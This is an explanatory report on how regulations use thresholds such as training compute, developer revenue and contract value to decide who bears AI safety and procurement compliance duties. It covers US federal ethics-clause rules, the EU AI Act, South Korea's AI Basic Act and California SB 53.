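# Thresholds for AI safety duties: compute, deployment scale and firm size

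## What does a threshold do in a regulation?

Governments have begun to place safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Depending on the law, a developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft or report serious incidents. The full duties apply only above a threshold, usually based on the amount of computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue, or both. Regulators in other fields have used thresholds for decades. Whether a US federal contract must include an ethics clause, for instance, depends on the contract's value and length.

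A line of this kind is a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares some quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. The report, which California's governor requested in 2024 to help the state decide how to govern AI, says thresholds are meant to spare some firms a burden and to concentrate a regulator's attention on others.

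### Why rules draw lines

Much of what a firm spends on compliance does not depend on its size. Whether it has ten customers or ten million, someone has to read the rule, work out what it requires, write procedures and set up records. If a safety programme cost every firm $2 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a firm with revenue of $10 million and 0.02% at a firm with revenue of $10 billion. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014), a paper on the website of the US Environmental Protection Agency, makes the general point that where compliance involves a fixed cost, the smallest firms face the highest average cost.

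In practice, the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest load. Trebbi and Zhang, whose findings appear in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, measured the share of US firms' labour costs that goes on regulatory tasks. They found that the share rises with firm size among small firms and falls with it among large ones. This may be because existing exemptions already shelter the smallest firms.

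A heavy load does not justify an exemption by itself, because the rule might still prevent more harm than it costs. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), turned this into a small model. Call the fixed cost of compliance F, the further cost per unit of size a, and the benefit of the rule per unit of size b. For a firm of size S, regulation costs more than it is worth when

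F + aS > bS, which is the same as S < F / (b − a).

In the invented example, suppose the programme costs $2 million plus 0.1% of revenue and prevents harm worth 1.1% of revenue. The break-even point is $2 million divided by 0.01, or $200 million of revenue. Below that, exempting a firm saves more in compliance costs than it loses in prevented harm. Bradford then tried other shapes for the benefit curve, including one where small firms cause more than their share of harm and one where large firms do. Each still had a break-even size. He was less confident after counting the cost of running the exemption and the cumulative effect of many rules, and concluded that exemptions may or may not be efficient in a particular case.

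The model assumes that as size approaches zero, so does the benefit of regulating. That is reasonable for a factory, since a factory with no output emits nothing. It is much less obvious for AI, where a company with hardly any revenue could in principle release a very capable AI model. Bradford does say that the right measure of size varies by rule (employees for wage law, output for pollution controls), but people still disagree about the right measure for AI safety duties.

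Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, raises a more general objection to exempting small firms: they may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt and because harmful activity moves towards them. In his model, higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold.

A regulator's limited capacity is another reason to set thresholds. An agency with a few dozen specialists cannot study every bank or every AI model. US banking law therefore singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets for closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for a similar approach to AI. They reason that the great majority of models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so a filter that is easy to apply saves effort for developers and officials.

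Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them at a single point. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California study, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) concede that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary. Drivers still need a number, because the alternative is a phrase that somebody has to interpret later. For example, EU data protection law requires impact assessments from organisations that process data "on a large scale", and Heim and Koessler note that it leaves member states to decide how large that is. A number fits the risk less well than good judgement would, but it lets a firm find out in advance whether the rule applies to it.

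### Four uses of a line

The simplest use of a threshold is as an on/off trigger, which applies the whole duty to everything above the line and nothing below it. Under US merger law, for example, only companies that exceed a certain size must notify the government and wait before they merge.

A threshold can also separate tiers, so that many firms have a light duty and those above the threshold have more. Bradford illustrates this with imaginary rules on access for disabled people, in which every new building needs Braille signs, medium-sized buildings also need flashing alarm lights, and large ones need lifts as well. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Tiers make it worthwhile to regulate some firms that a single heavy rule would have to leave out. There is still a case for a full exemption at the bottom, because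 even the lightest tier has some fixed cost.

Third, a threshold can create a rebuttable presumption. The regulator assumes that a firm or product that crosses the threshold belongs in the regulated class, but the firm may offer evidence that it does not. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations this way. A firm that the threshold misclassifies can then argue its case with the regulator, which is usually less of a burden than spending years under the wrong duties.

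An exemption releases some parties from a duty that otherwise applies to everyone. US employers with at most ten workers, for instance, do not have to keep certain logs of workplace injuries. This differs from an inverted trigger when the duty and the exemption depend on different measures. A law could attach duties to powerful models but exempt small companies, so a small company's powerful model would not be covered. An exemption also need not depend on a number. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a developer might apply for release from a duty after months of use in which its model has not materially added to the risk in question.

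### Two ways to get it wrong

Regulators can seldom measure danger directly, so they measure a proxy for it. Any threshold set on a proxy can cover harmless cases, which lawyers call being over-inclusive, and can also miss dangerous ones, which they call being under-inclusive.

Suppose a hundred companies each build an AI model, and five of the models are dangerous. A spending threshold covers ten of the companies, including four of the five with dangerous models. Six companies therefore do compliance work that makes no one safer, and one dangerous model goes unexamined. The regulator could lower the threshold enough to cover the fifth dangerous model, but that might also bring in another thirty harmless companies. Raising the threshold would exempt most of the six, but might also exempt one of the four. With the same proxy, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. Reducing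 both requires a better proxy or a second check on the companies above the threshold.

How much each error matters depends on what the regulation requires above the threshold. If the duty is only to notify the government, wrongly including a harmless firm does little damage, so the threshold can be low. The same mistake matters more when the duty is expensive. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude proxies should be used for inexpensive, provisional requirements, and that more expensive and final ones need a measure closer to the risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), training compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead at all.

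### What makes a good proxy

A proxy should correlate with the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A water pollution rule based on the number of windows in a factory would be easy to enforce but useless, because the number of windows doesn't show how much the factory pollutes.

Timing matters almost as much, because the regulator needs the figure before the harm occurs, and preferably before the developer makes the choices the rule is meant to influence. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of requirements on training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after release that its model is over the threshold.

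The figure should also be easy to check, including for outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues refer to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Few concluded that they were, a result the paper calls "widespread null compliance".

Finally, a good proxy is hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker. Heim and Koessler argue that computation is harder to game, because training with less of it, using the same methods, usually produces a less capable model. They accept that better methods gradually reduce the computation needed for a given ability, but they count that as technical progress rather than evasion. The effect on the regulation's coverage is much the same either way.

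Heim and Koessler also favor a proxy that rises with the developer's spending, because the burden then falls on developers who can afford it. Arnold and Bernardo add flexibility, meaning that the proxy stays accurate over time or is easy to update. They rate training compute as less flexible than direct measures of capability or risk.

### Training compute, FLOP and inference compute

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. This takes a great many arithmetic operations, and their total number is called training compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

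The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, a thousand of these chips would take roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take roughly a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more chips or more time because they do not keep chips at their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. These estimates rest on what they call an optimistic assumption about the hourly price and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

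Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference compute is the computation this takes. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and the model uses what it learned in training to work out an itinerary. Each word of the answer takes some computation. Reasoning systems use far more inference compute because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Over the past decade, most progress came from larger training runs, but more of the recent gains have come from refinement after the first, largest stage of training and from extra computation during use. A threshold on training compute does not reflect how long a model later takes on each answer or how many people use it.

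### The kinds of threshold open to AI law

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds for AI developers into four kinds, according to what the regulator measures, and pair each with a threshold from another field.

| What the line measures | Possible measure for AI | Comparable line elsewhere | When the figure exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from injury logs for firms with at most 10 workers | At any time |
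| The cost of the model | Training compute | US air-pollution permits for facilities that emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type | As an estimate, before training |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts of lead per million in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | 45 million monthly users under the EU's Digital Services Act | After release |

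The air-pollution example doesn't quite fit its row, since tons of pollutant are much closer to a measure of harm than of cost. The classification is still useful because it separates questions that debates about AI thresholds tend to mix up: how big the company is, how much it spent, what the model can do and how many people depend on it.

By default, they advise choosing the measure that matches the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, headcount or revenue is a sensible measure. If they worry about misuse of a particular ability, they should look at test results for that ability. If they worry about disruption from a system everyone relies on, they should look at its use.

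This advice is hard to follow in practice. They describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure. The last column of the table shows much of the difficulty. Test results and user numbers are closest to the risk, but they arrive late. Bommasani and colleagues add that it is unclear which tests deserve trust, and that developers who publish their models for anyone to download may not know how many people use them. Training compute is available early and the methods for measuring it are fairly settled, but it is a limited predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or who adopts it.

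They are most sceptical of using company size as a threshold. The Chinese firm DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may have few employees compared with established corporations. A threshold based on size alone could miss developers like these and catch a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Arnold and Bernardo agree that compute, combined with other measures, is currently the better choice.

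Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter that picks out developers for a closer look. Heim and Koessler had reached nearly the same position a year earlier, though with more enthusiasm for compute. They point to a precedent in environmental regulation. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses the ecological risk from contaminants, it first checks whether their concentration exceeds a set level, and assesses the risk more thoroughly only if it does.

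## How do procurement rules decide which contractors need a compliance programme?

Most of the terms in US federal agency contracts come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It contains standard clauses, with instructions on when to use each one for contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government. A firm whose contract contains clause 52.203-13, on business ethics, must write a code of conduct, report certain crimes and, in many cases, run a programme to prevent and detect wrongdoing.

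The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.1004 Contract clauses* sets the threshold. Contracting officers insert the compliance clause if they expect the contract to be worth more than $7.5 million and the work to take 120 days or more. The amount was $5 million in 2007 and has risen periodically since. How much of the clause applies depends on whether the firm is a small business and whether the government is buying commercial products or services.

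Contractors below the threshold face a softer policy. Since 2007 the FAR has stated that every contractor "should" have a written code, backed by training and controls suited to its size. National Law Review explains that the clause makes this expectation a binding contract term.

### What the clause requires

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, the contractor has 30 days from the award to write a code of business ethics and make it available to every employee working on the contract. It must also take reasonable care to prevent and detect crime. These duties apply to firms of every size.

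Within 90 days the contractor must set up a training programme and an internal control system, though the contracting officer can extend this deadline. Someone senior must run the control system, with enough resources to make it work. The system must include regular audits and risk assessments, discipline for misconduct, and a hotline or similar channel for employees to report suspicions anonymously or confidentially. The firm must check that it isn't putting people with a record of such misconduct into management. It must also cooperate fully with government investigators, although it doesn't have to give up attorney-client privilege. Small businesses are exempt from this part of the clause, as are firms of any size if the contract is for a commercial product or service.

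The disclosure duty, by contrast, has no exemption for small firms or commercial sales. A contractor must report in writing to the agency's inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing there, if it has credible evidence that a manager, employee, agent or subcontractor has committed fraud, bribery, or a conflict-of-interest or gratuity offence connected with the contract. It must also report violations of the civil False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

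Small firms have a narrower duty to disclose, which covers only violations connected with the contract in question and its subcontracts. A firm that must run a control system has to disclose violations connected with any of its government contracts, and the duty for each contract lasts until at least three years after final payment.

Contractors must also include the clause in subcontracts that exceed the same dollar threshold and last more than 120 days, a requirement procurement lawyers call flow-down. The test for main contracts is worded slightly differently and also covers those lasting exactly 120 days. Subcontractors report violations directly to the inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer, which matters if the main contractor is the one breaking the rules.

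When the government adopted the rule in 2007, it did not require contracting officers to verify compliance and did not expect to review programmes routinely unless a problem arose. Main contractors only had to confirm that a subcontractor's programme existed, not assess its quality. The government later tightened the rule by making it a contract-administration task to ensure that the contractor has implemented the clause (Federal Register, 2011).

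Under FAR 3.1003, the government can also suspend or bar a firm from federal contracts if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose the listed violations in time, whether or not the firm's contract contains the clause. The threshold therefore determines which firms must build a system for finding misconduct, but firms below it can still be penalised for concealing misconduct they already know about.

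### Why contract value?

Contract value is a proxy for the public money at stake. The contracting officer needs this figure anyway, so using it as a threshold adds almost no work.

In the Federal Register's *FAR Case 2006-007, Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2007), the two councils that drafted the rule explained the original $5 million threshold in response to public comments. Three commenters wanted no threshold, but the councils replied that the costs of a mandatory programme might outweigh the benefits on smaller contracts. Another thought $5 million was too low and would drive away small and medium-sized companies. The councils answered that the Department of Defense, which deals with more contractors than any other agency, already used $5 million for its own ethics policy.

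Neither answer included a calculation. The only cost figure in the discussion came from the Chief Counsel for Advocacy at the Small Business Administration (SBA), who cited an estimate of at least $10,000 to set up an ethics programme and control system. If $10,000 were the whole cost and the firm had a single contract, the programme would break even by preventing losses worth 0.2% of a $5 million contract, or 2% of a $500,000 contract. The real cost is higher, because the estimate left out upkeep and regular training. But even a $100,000 programme would break even on a $5 million contract by preventing losses of 2%. The threshold may well have been higher than a cost-benefit test would have set it, though nobody seems to have measured how much fraud these programmes prevent.

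One commenter objected to using contract value, arguing that a contractor's work and responsibilities are a better guide to whether it needs ethics rules. An adviser on a $1 million contract who helps an agency choose its suppliers may have more opportunity for corruption than a company pouring $10 million of concrete. The councils did not really dispute this, but said that federal contractors do too many kinds of complicated work for the government to sort them that way, and that monetary thresholds or size standards were more realistic.

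The government's own ethics office described conflict-of-interest problems on two contracts that fell below the rule's value threshold. The councils replied that the contractor's real failure was leaving required conflict-of-interest clauses out of its subcontracts and consulting agreements. That may be right about this case, but it doesn't show that small contracts are safe.

The value threshold also applies to each contract separately. A firm with ten $7 million contracts has no duties under the clause, while a firm with a single $8 million contract lasting a year is covered. One commenter proposed considering the firm's size and its volume of federal work over a longer period instead. The councils accepted the point about size but kept the test on individual contracts.

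### Why 120 days?

The duration test limits the requirement to contracts long enough for a firm to build a programme and benefit from it. A firm that has 90 days to set up a control system would get little use from it on a contract that ends on day 60.

Five commenters thought 120 days was too short, because a firm could take the full 90 days to set up its system and then run it for only the last 30. Some wanted a minimum of a year. The councils pointed out that a programme set up for a short contract will already be in place if the contractor wins further work. They added that many emergency contracts are short and are "the very type of contract that needs to be covered".

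This is a good argument against a one-year minimum, but it also applies to the 120-day minimum. After a disaster, an agency may spend a lot of money quickly, with less competition and less checking than usual, and finish within three months. The duration test leaves those contracts out because a new programme would come too late, even though the risk of fraud may be high.

The FAR's clause on fraud hotline posters has the same $7.5 million threshold but no minimum duration. Putting up a poster takes very little time, so there is no reason to exempt short contracts. Agencies can set a lower threshold for posters. The Interior Department, in *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, uses $3 million and adds its own 120-day test. The department still instructs officers to replace the figure "$5,000,000" in the clause, although the government-wide figure is now $7.5 million.

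### Why exempt small firms from the programme?

Small companies can win valuable contracts, as construction firms pointed out in 2007. At the time, a general contractor counted as small if its average annual revenue was $31 million or less. Small contractors regularly carried out federal building contracts, which typically exceeded $5 million, so the value test gave them little protection. The separate size test addresses whether a firm can afford a programme.

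The first draft of the rule had no size threshold. It required each contractor to have a programme "suitable to the size of the company", and many commenters said they could not tell what would be acceptable. The councils acknowledged the confusion and the "difficulty and great expense" of formal training and controls for a small business. In the final rule they dropped the flexible wording, kept the code for everyone and limited the programme to larger firms.

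The same document also contains evidence against exempting small firms. To explain why a voluntary policy was no longer enough, the councils cited the Army official who decides whether to suspend or bar contractors. He said that most of the small businesses he came across in misconduct reviews had no compliance programme, although defence policy already recommended one. These firms were already under review, so they are weak evidence about small contractors in general. Still, the councils used small firms' lack of programmes as an argument for a mandatory rule and then exempted small firms from having one. They noted that if a small business later got into trouble, the government would probably deal with its training and controls during a lawsuit or a debarment case, which means these firms tend to get a programme after the harm has occurred.

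A small firm's contract still has to contain the full clause, because the firm might hire a large subcontractor. If contracting officers left it out, a large company could avoid the programme by working as a small firm's subcontractor.

The exemption for commercial purchases is based on a federal law, Public Law 103-355, rather than on risk or ability to pay. The law directs agencies to buy commercial items on terms as close as practicable to those of the ordinary market, where codes of ethics are encouraged but not compulsory. Three commenters objected that the exemption removed a major segment of federal purchasing from the rule. It could matter a good deal for AI, because a company that sells the government roughly the same chatbot service it sells to businesses would probably be selling a commercial service. It would then need a code but no compliance programme, whatever its size.

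### How Congress wrote the threshold into law

The 2007 rule did not require disclosure. After objections, the councils had moved that requirement to a separate rulemaking, which the Justice Department had requested. According to the Federal Register notice of that proposal, the department wanted contractors to maintain specific internal controls and to notify contracting officers of crimes without delay.

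The 2007 rule also exempted commercial contracts and contracts performed entirely abroad from the clause. The Federal Register (2008) notice of a revised proposal traced the overseas exemption to defence rules on hotline posters. Requiring posters makes little sense at overseas sites that US inspectors rarely visit, but that hardly justifies excusing contractors from reporting bribery there.

In 2008, Title VI, Chapter 1 of Public Law 110-252 required the regulators to mandate timely notice of crimes and overpayments, including on commercial and overseas contracts. It covered contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days. Congress adopted the $5 million figure within a year of the councils borrowing it from defence policy.

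*FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (Federal Register, 2008), the final rule, states that it implements this law, but it still excused small businesses and commercial contracts from the control system. As a result, the most expensive duty now has the most exemptions, while the duty to report known crimes has none above the threshold.

### Three contracts

These invented examples show how the tests combine. None of the goods is a commercial product except the generators.

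| Contract | Over $7.5 million? | 120 days or more? | What the contractor owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large manufacturer delivers $40 million of generators in 90 days after a hurricane | Yes | No | Nothing under the clause |
| A small engineering firm designs custom sensors for $20 million over two years | Yes | Yes | Code and disclosure |
| A large software company builds a custom payroll system for $9 million over 18 months | Yes | Yes | Code, disclosure, training and internal controls |

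The generator contract involves the most public money but brings no duties under the clause, because it ends too soon. The Public Contracting Institute remarks that the threshold often excludes quick deliveries of products. The manufacturer may well have a compliance programme anyway if it has other federal contracts.

The sensor contract meets both tests for the clause, but the firm is small enough to be exempt from the compliance programme. Suppose it pays a large electronics manufacturer $8 million over a year to make a custom component. The firm must still include the clause in that subcontract, and the manufacturer must have the full programme. A $3 million subcontract with the same manufacturer would carry no duties under the clause.

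The payroll contract is the smallest of the three but has the heaviest duties. The company would have fewer duties if the agency instead bought a subscription to its ordinary payroll product. That would be a commercial service, so only the code and disclosure duties would apply.

### Estimating value and splitting purchases

Contracting officers have to decide whether to include the clause before the contract's final cost is known, so the test uses expected value. In 2007, a commenter asked whether this should include option years, which are extensions the government may choose to buy later, and suggested counting only the first year. The councils cited FAR 1.108(c), the general rule for dollar thresholds, which uses the final anticipated value, including all options. If a contract sets a maximum quantity or a ceiling price, that value is the highest amount the government might pay.

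Suppose a contract costs $2.5 million a year for two years, with three optional years at the same price. The agency has committed to only $5 million, but the optional years count towards the threshold, so the contract is valued at $12.5 million and the clause applies. If the agency never takes up the options, the contractor will have done the extra compliance work on a $5 million contract. Leaving options out would create a worse problem, because an agency could keep almost any contract below the threshold by making the first period short.

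The FAR's rules on procurement integrity take a similar approach. To decide whether a contract is "in excess of $10,000,000", they count all options and, where the agency will place orders over time, the estimated total of those orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring reproduces this definition in its *FAR Part 3 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and rewritten text.

An agency could still try to split one purchase into several contracts. The long-standing text of FAR 13.003 forbids officers to do this merely to use the simplified procedures for small purchases or to avoid rules that apply to all but the smallest purchases. The rule is meant mainly to protect competition, but it also makes it harder to split a $14 million job into two $7 million jobs without a real reason.

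The government estimates the value of the contract, so a contractor cannot avoid the duty simply by reporting a lower figure. This protection is weaker for subcontracts. A main contractor decides how to divide the work among its suppliers, and the flow-down paragraph of the ethics clause does not tell it to add together several subcontracts with the same firm. Two $6 million subcontracts to the same firm would each fall below the threshold.

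European rules estimate a contract's value in much the same way, but their thresholds mainly place duties on the public body. The American clause uses a much higher threshold to regulate how the supplier runs its business. Under the EU's Directive 2014/24, a public body that expects to spend more than a set amount (about €140,000 for most central-government purchases of goods and services) must advertise the contract across the EU and follow set procedures. The estimate includes options and renewals, and the buyer may not subdivide a purchase to avoid the rules. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 likewise bases the estimate on the most the buyer could expect to pay.

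### The overhaul of the FAR

The US government is now rewriting the whole FAR. An executive order of April 2025 called for a shorter regulation containing only provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound procurement. So far the ethics clause remains, and the edition of the FAR in force from March 2026 includes the $7.5 million and 120-day tests.

Agencies began using rewritten text before the formal changes through class deviations, which are official permissions to depart from the published regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025) issued one covering Parts 1 to 53. In its *Class Deviation*, DoD told defence contracting officers to use a revised Part 3, which contains the ethics rules, from February 2026. In Crowell & Moring's comparison, the revised part still includes the contractor code.

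The permanent changes are going through public consultation. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced a first set of proposed rules, and the proposal for Part 3 came out on 23 June. It keeps the requirements for contractor codes of ethics, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*. The clause may get a new number because the regulators are considering moving every clause to a new subpart (*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). Another June proposal, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would move the conventions on dollar thresholds from section 1.108 to 1.107.

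### How the government buys AI

Federal policy on AI purchases mostly looks at what the contractor's product will do, an approach the councils rejected as impractical in 2007. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, issued the same month, covers purchasing, including how a supplier may use government data and how easily the agency can change suppliers. It excludes common commercial products in which AI is only an embedded feature. Both memoranda set their scope by the type of AI and its use, not by contract price.

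Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, is broader. It calls for terms on political neutrality and truthfulness in every new federal contract for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It too sets no minimum contract value.

Contract price would be a poor guide to which AI contractors need a compliance programme. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates shared contracts for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their AI systems to agencies for $1. An agency could use one of these systems to help decide who receives benefits, yet the $1 contract would be far below the threshold of about $7.5 million for requiring an ethics code.

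## Which AI laws draw lines by compute or company size?

The European Union, South Korea and California already have duties in force for developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three American states also use the developer's revenue as a second threshold. The main AI safety laws do not use contract value, which would miss an AI company that charges an agency $1. Congress has passed no equivalent law, but has one detailed bill before it.

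The table shows the legal position in December 2026. The measures in the last two rows have no legal effect today, but the American compute figure comes from them.

| Instrument | What it measures | Line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Commission guidelines | Training compute and type of output | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force since August 2025 |
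| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force since August 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | Training compute, state of the technology, degree of risk | 10^26 FLOP, with the other two conditions | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then group revenue | 10^26 operations, then $500 million a year | Reports on models and incidents, then a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
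| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | Similar duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Similar duties, plus yearly audits | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending over 36 months | 10^26 operations, then $50 million and $1 billion, then $5 billion and $10 billion | Reports, then a framework and audits, then a licensed evaluator | Bill in the US House |
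| Anthropic's draft bill | Training compute | Reportedly 10^25 operations | Testing and independent evaluation | Draft |
| 2026 US executive order | An official's judgement | No number | A place in a voluntary scheme | Issued |
| 2023 US executive order | Training compute | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
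| California SB 1047 | Training compute and its cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition of these models contains no number, though Recital 98, part of its explanatory preamble, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data are general enough. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, issued guidelines under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats this compute figure as indicative, so a model built only to transcribe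 speech can exceed it and still fall outside the definition, because it performs one narrow task.

A 10^23 FLOP training run would cost about $70,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which means many small companies can reach this first threshold. The duties above it are fairly light. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

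The EU AI Act applies heavier duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to establish directly, so Article 51 presumes a model has them when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so they usually know in advance. The guidelines therefore expect them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts, and a notification can be due before the model exists.

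With its notification, the developer may submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. For example, if a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and it turns out much weaker than its competitors, the company could submit test results to show this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment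 after six months if it has new reasons.

This procedure can correct both errors a proxy can cause, but wrongly including a model is easier to correct than missing one. A developer above the threshold has good reason to contest a wrong classification, and it holds the evidence. Nobody has to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold, so officials or the scientific panel must first notice the model and then make the case themselves.

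Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The exemption for open-source models does not apply to systemic-risk models. The developer's size does not affect whether a model is covered, only the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

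### South Korea's extra conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places safety duties on systems above a compute level set by government decree, which is 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced current technology and carries a risk of serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and run a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents.

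In the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers the duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption, and a model below that threshold may still be covered. South Korea's safety duties do not apply to a model below 10^26 FLOP, and may not apply to one above it. The Korean design is less likely than the EU's to burden a harmless model, but more likely to miss a dangerous one that took little compute.

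South Korea also requires a foreign AI business without an office in the country to appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, since these specialised models might be dangerous with less compute. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions to replace them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

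California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered modified versions of these models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed obligations on compute providers and auditors, whereas the later SB 53 and RAISE Act cover only developers.

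Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His objection applies to both bills, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so covering the wrong developers matters less.

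### The two-step design in California

SB 53 classifies developers first by training compute and then by their group's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A company can therefore enter this lower tier on the first day of a training run.

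A frontier developer enters the upper tier, "large frontier developer", if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large. A start-up with a wealthy investor that does not control it is judged on its own revenue.

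Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report such risk.

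Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, protect models from theft and decide whether to release them. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. These developers must summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

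The revenue threshold also affects enforcement. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

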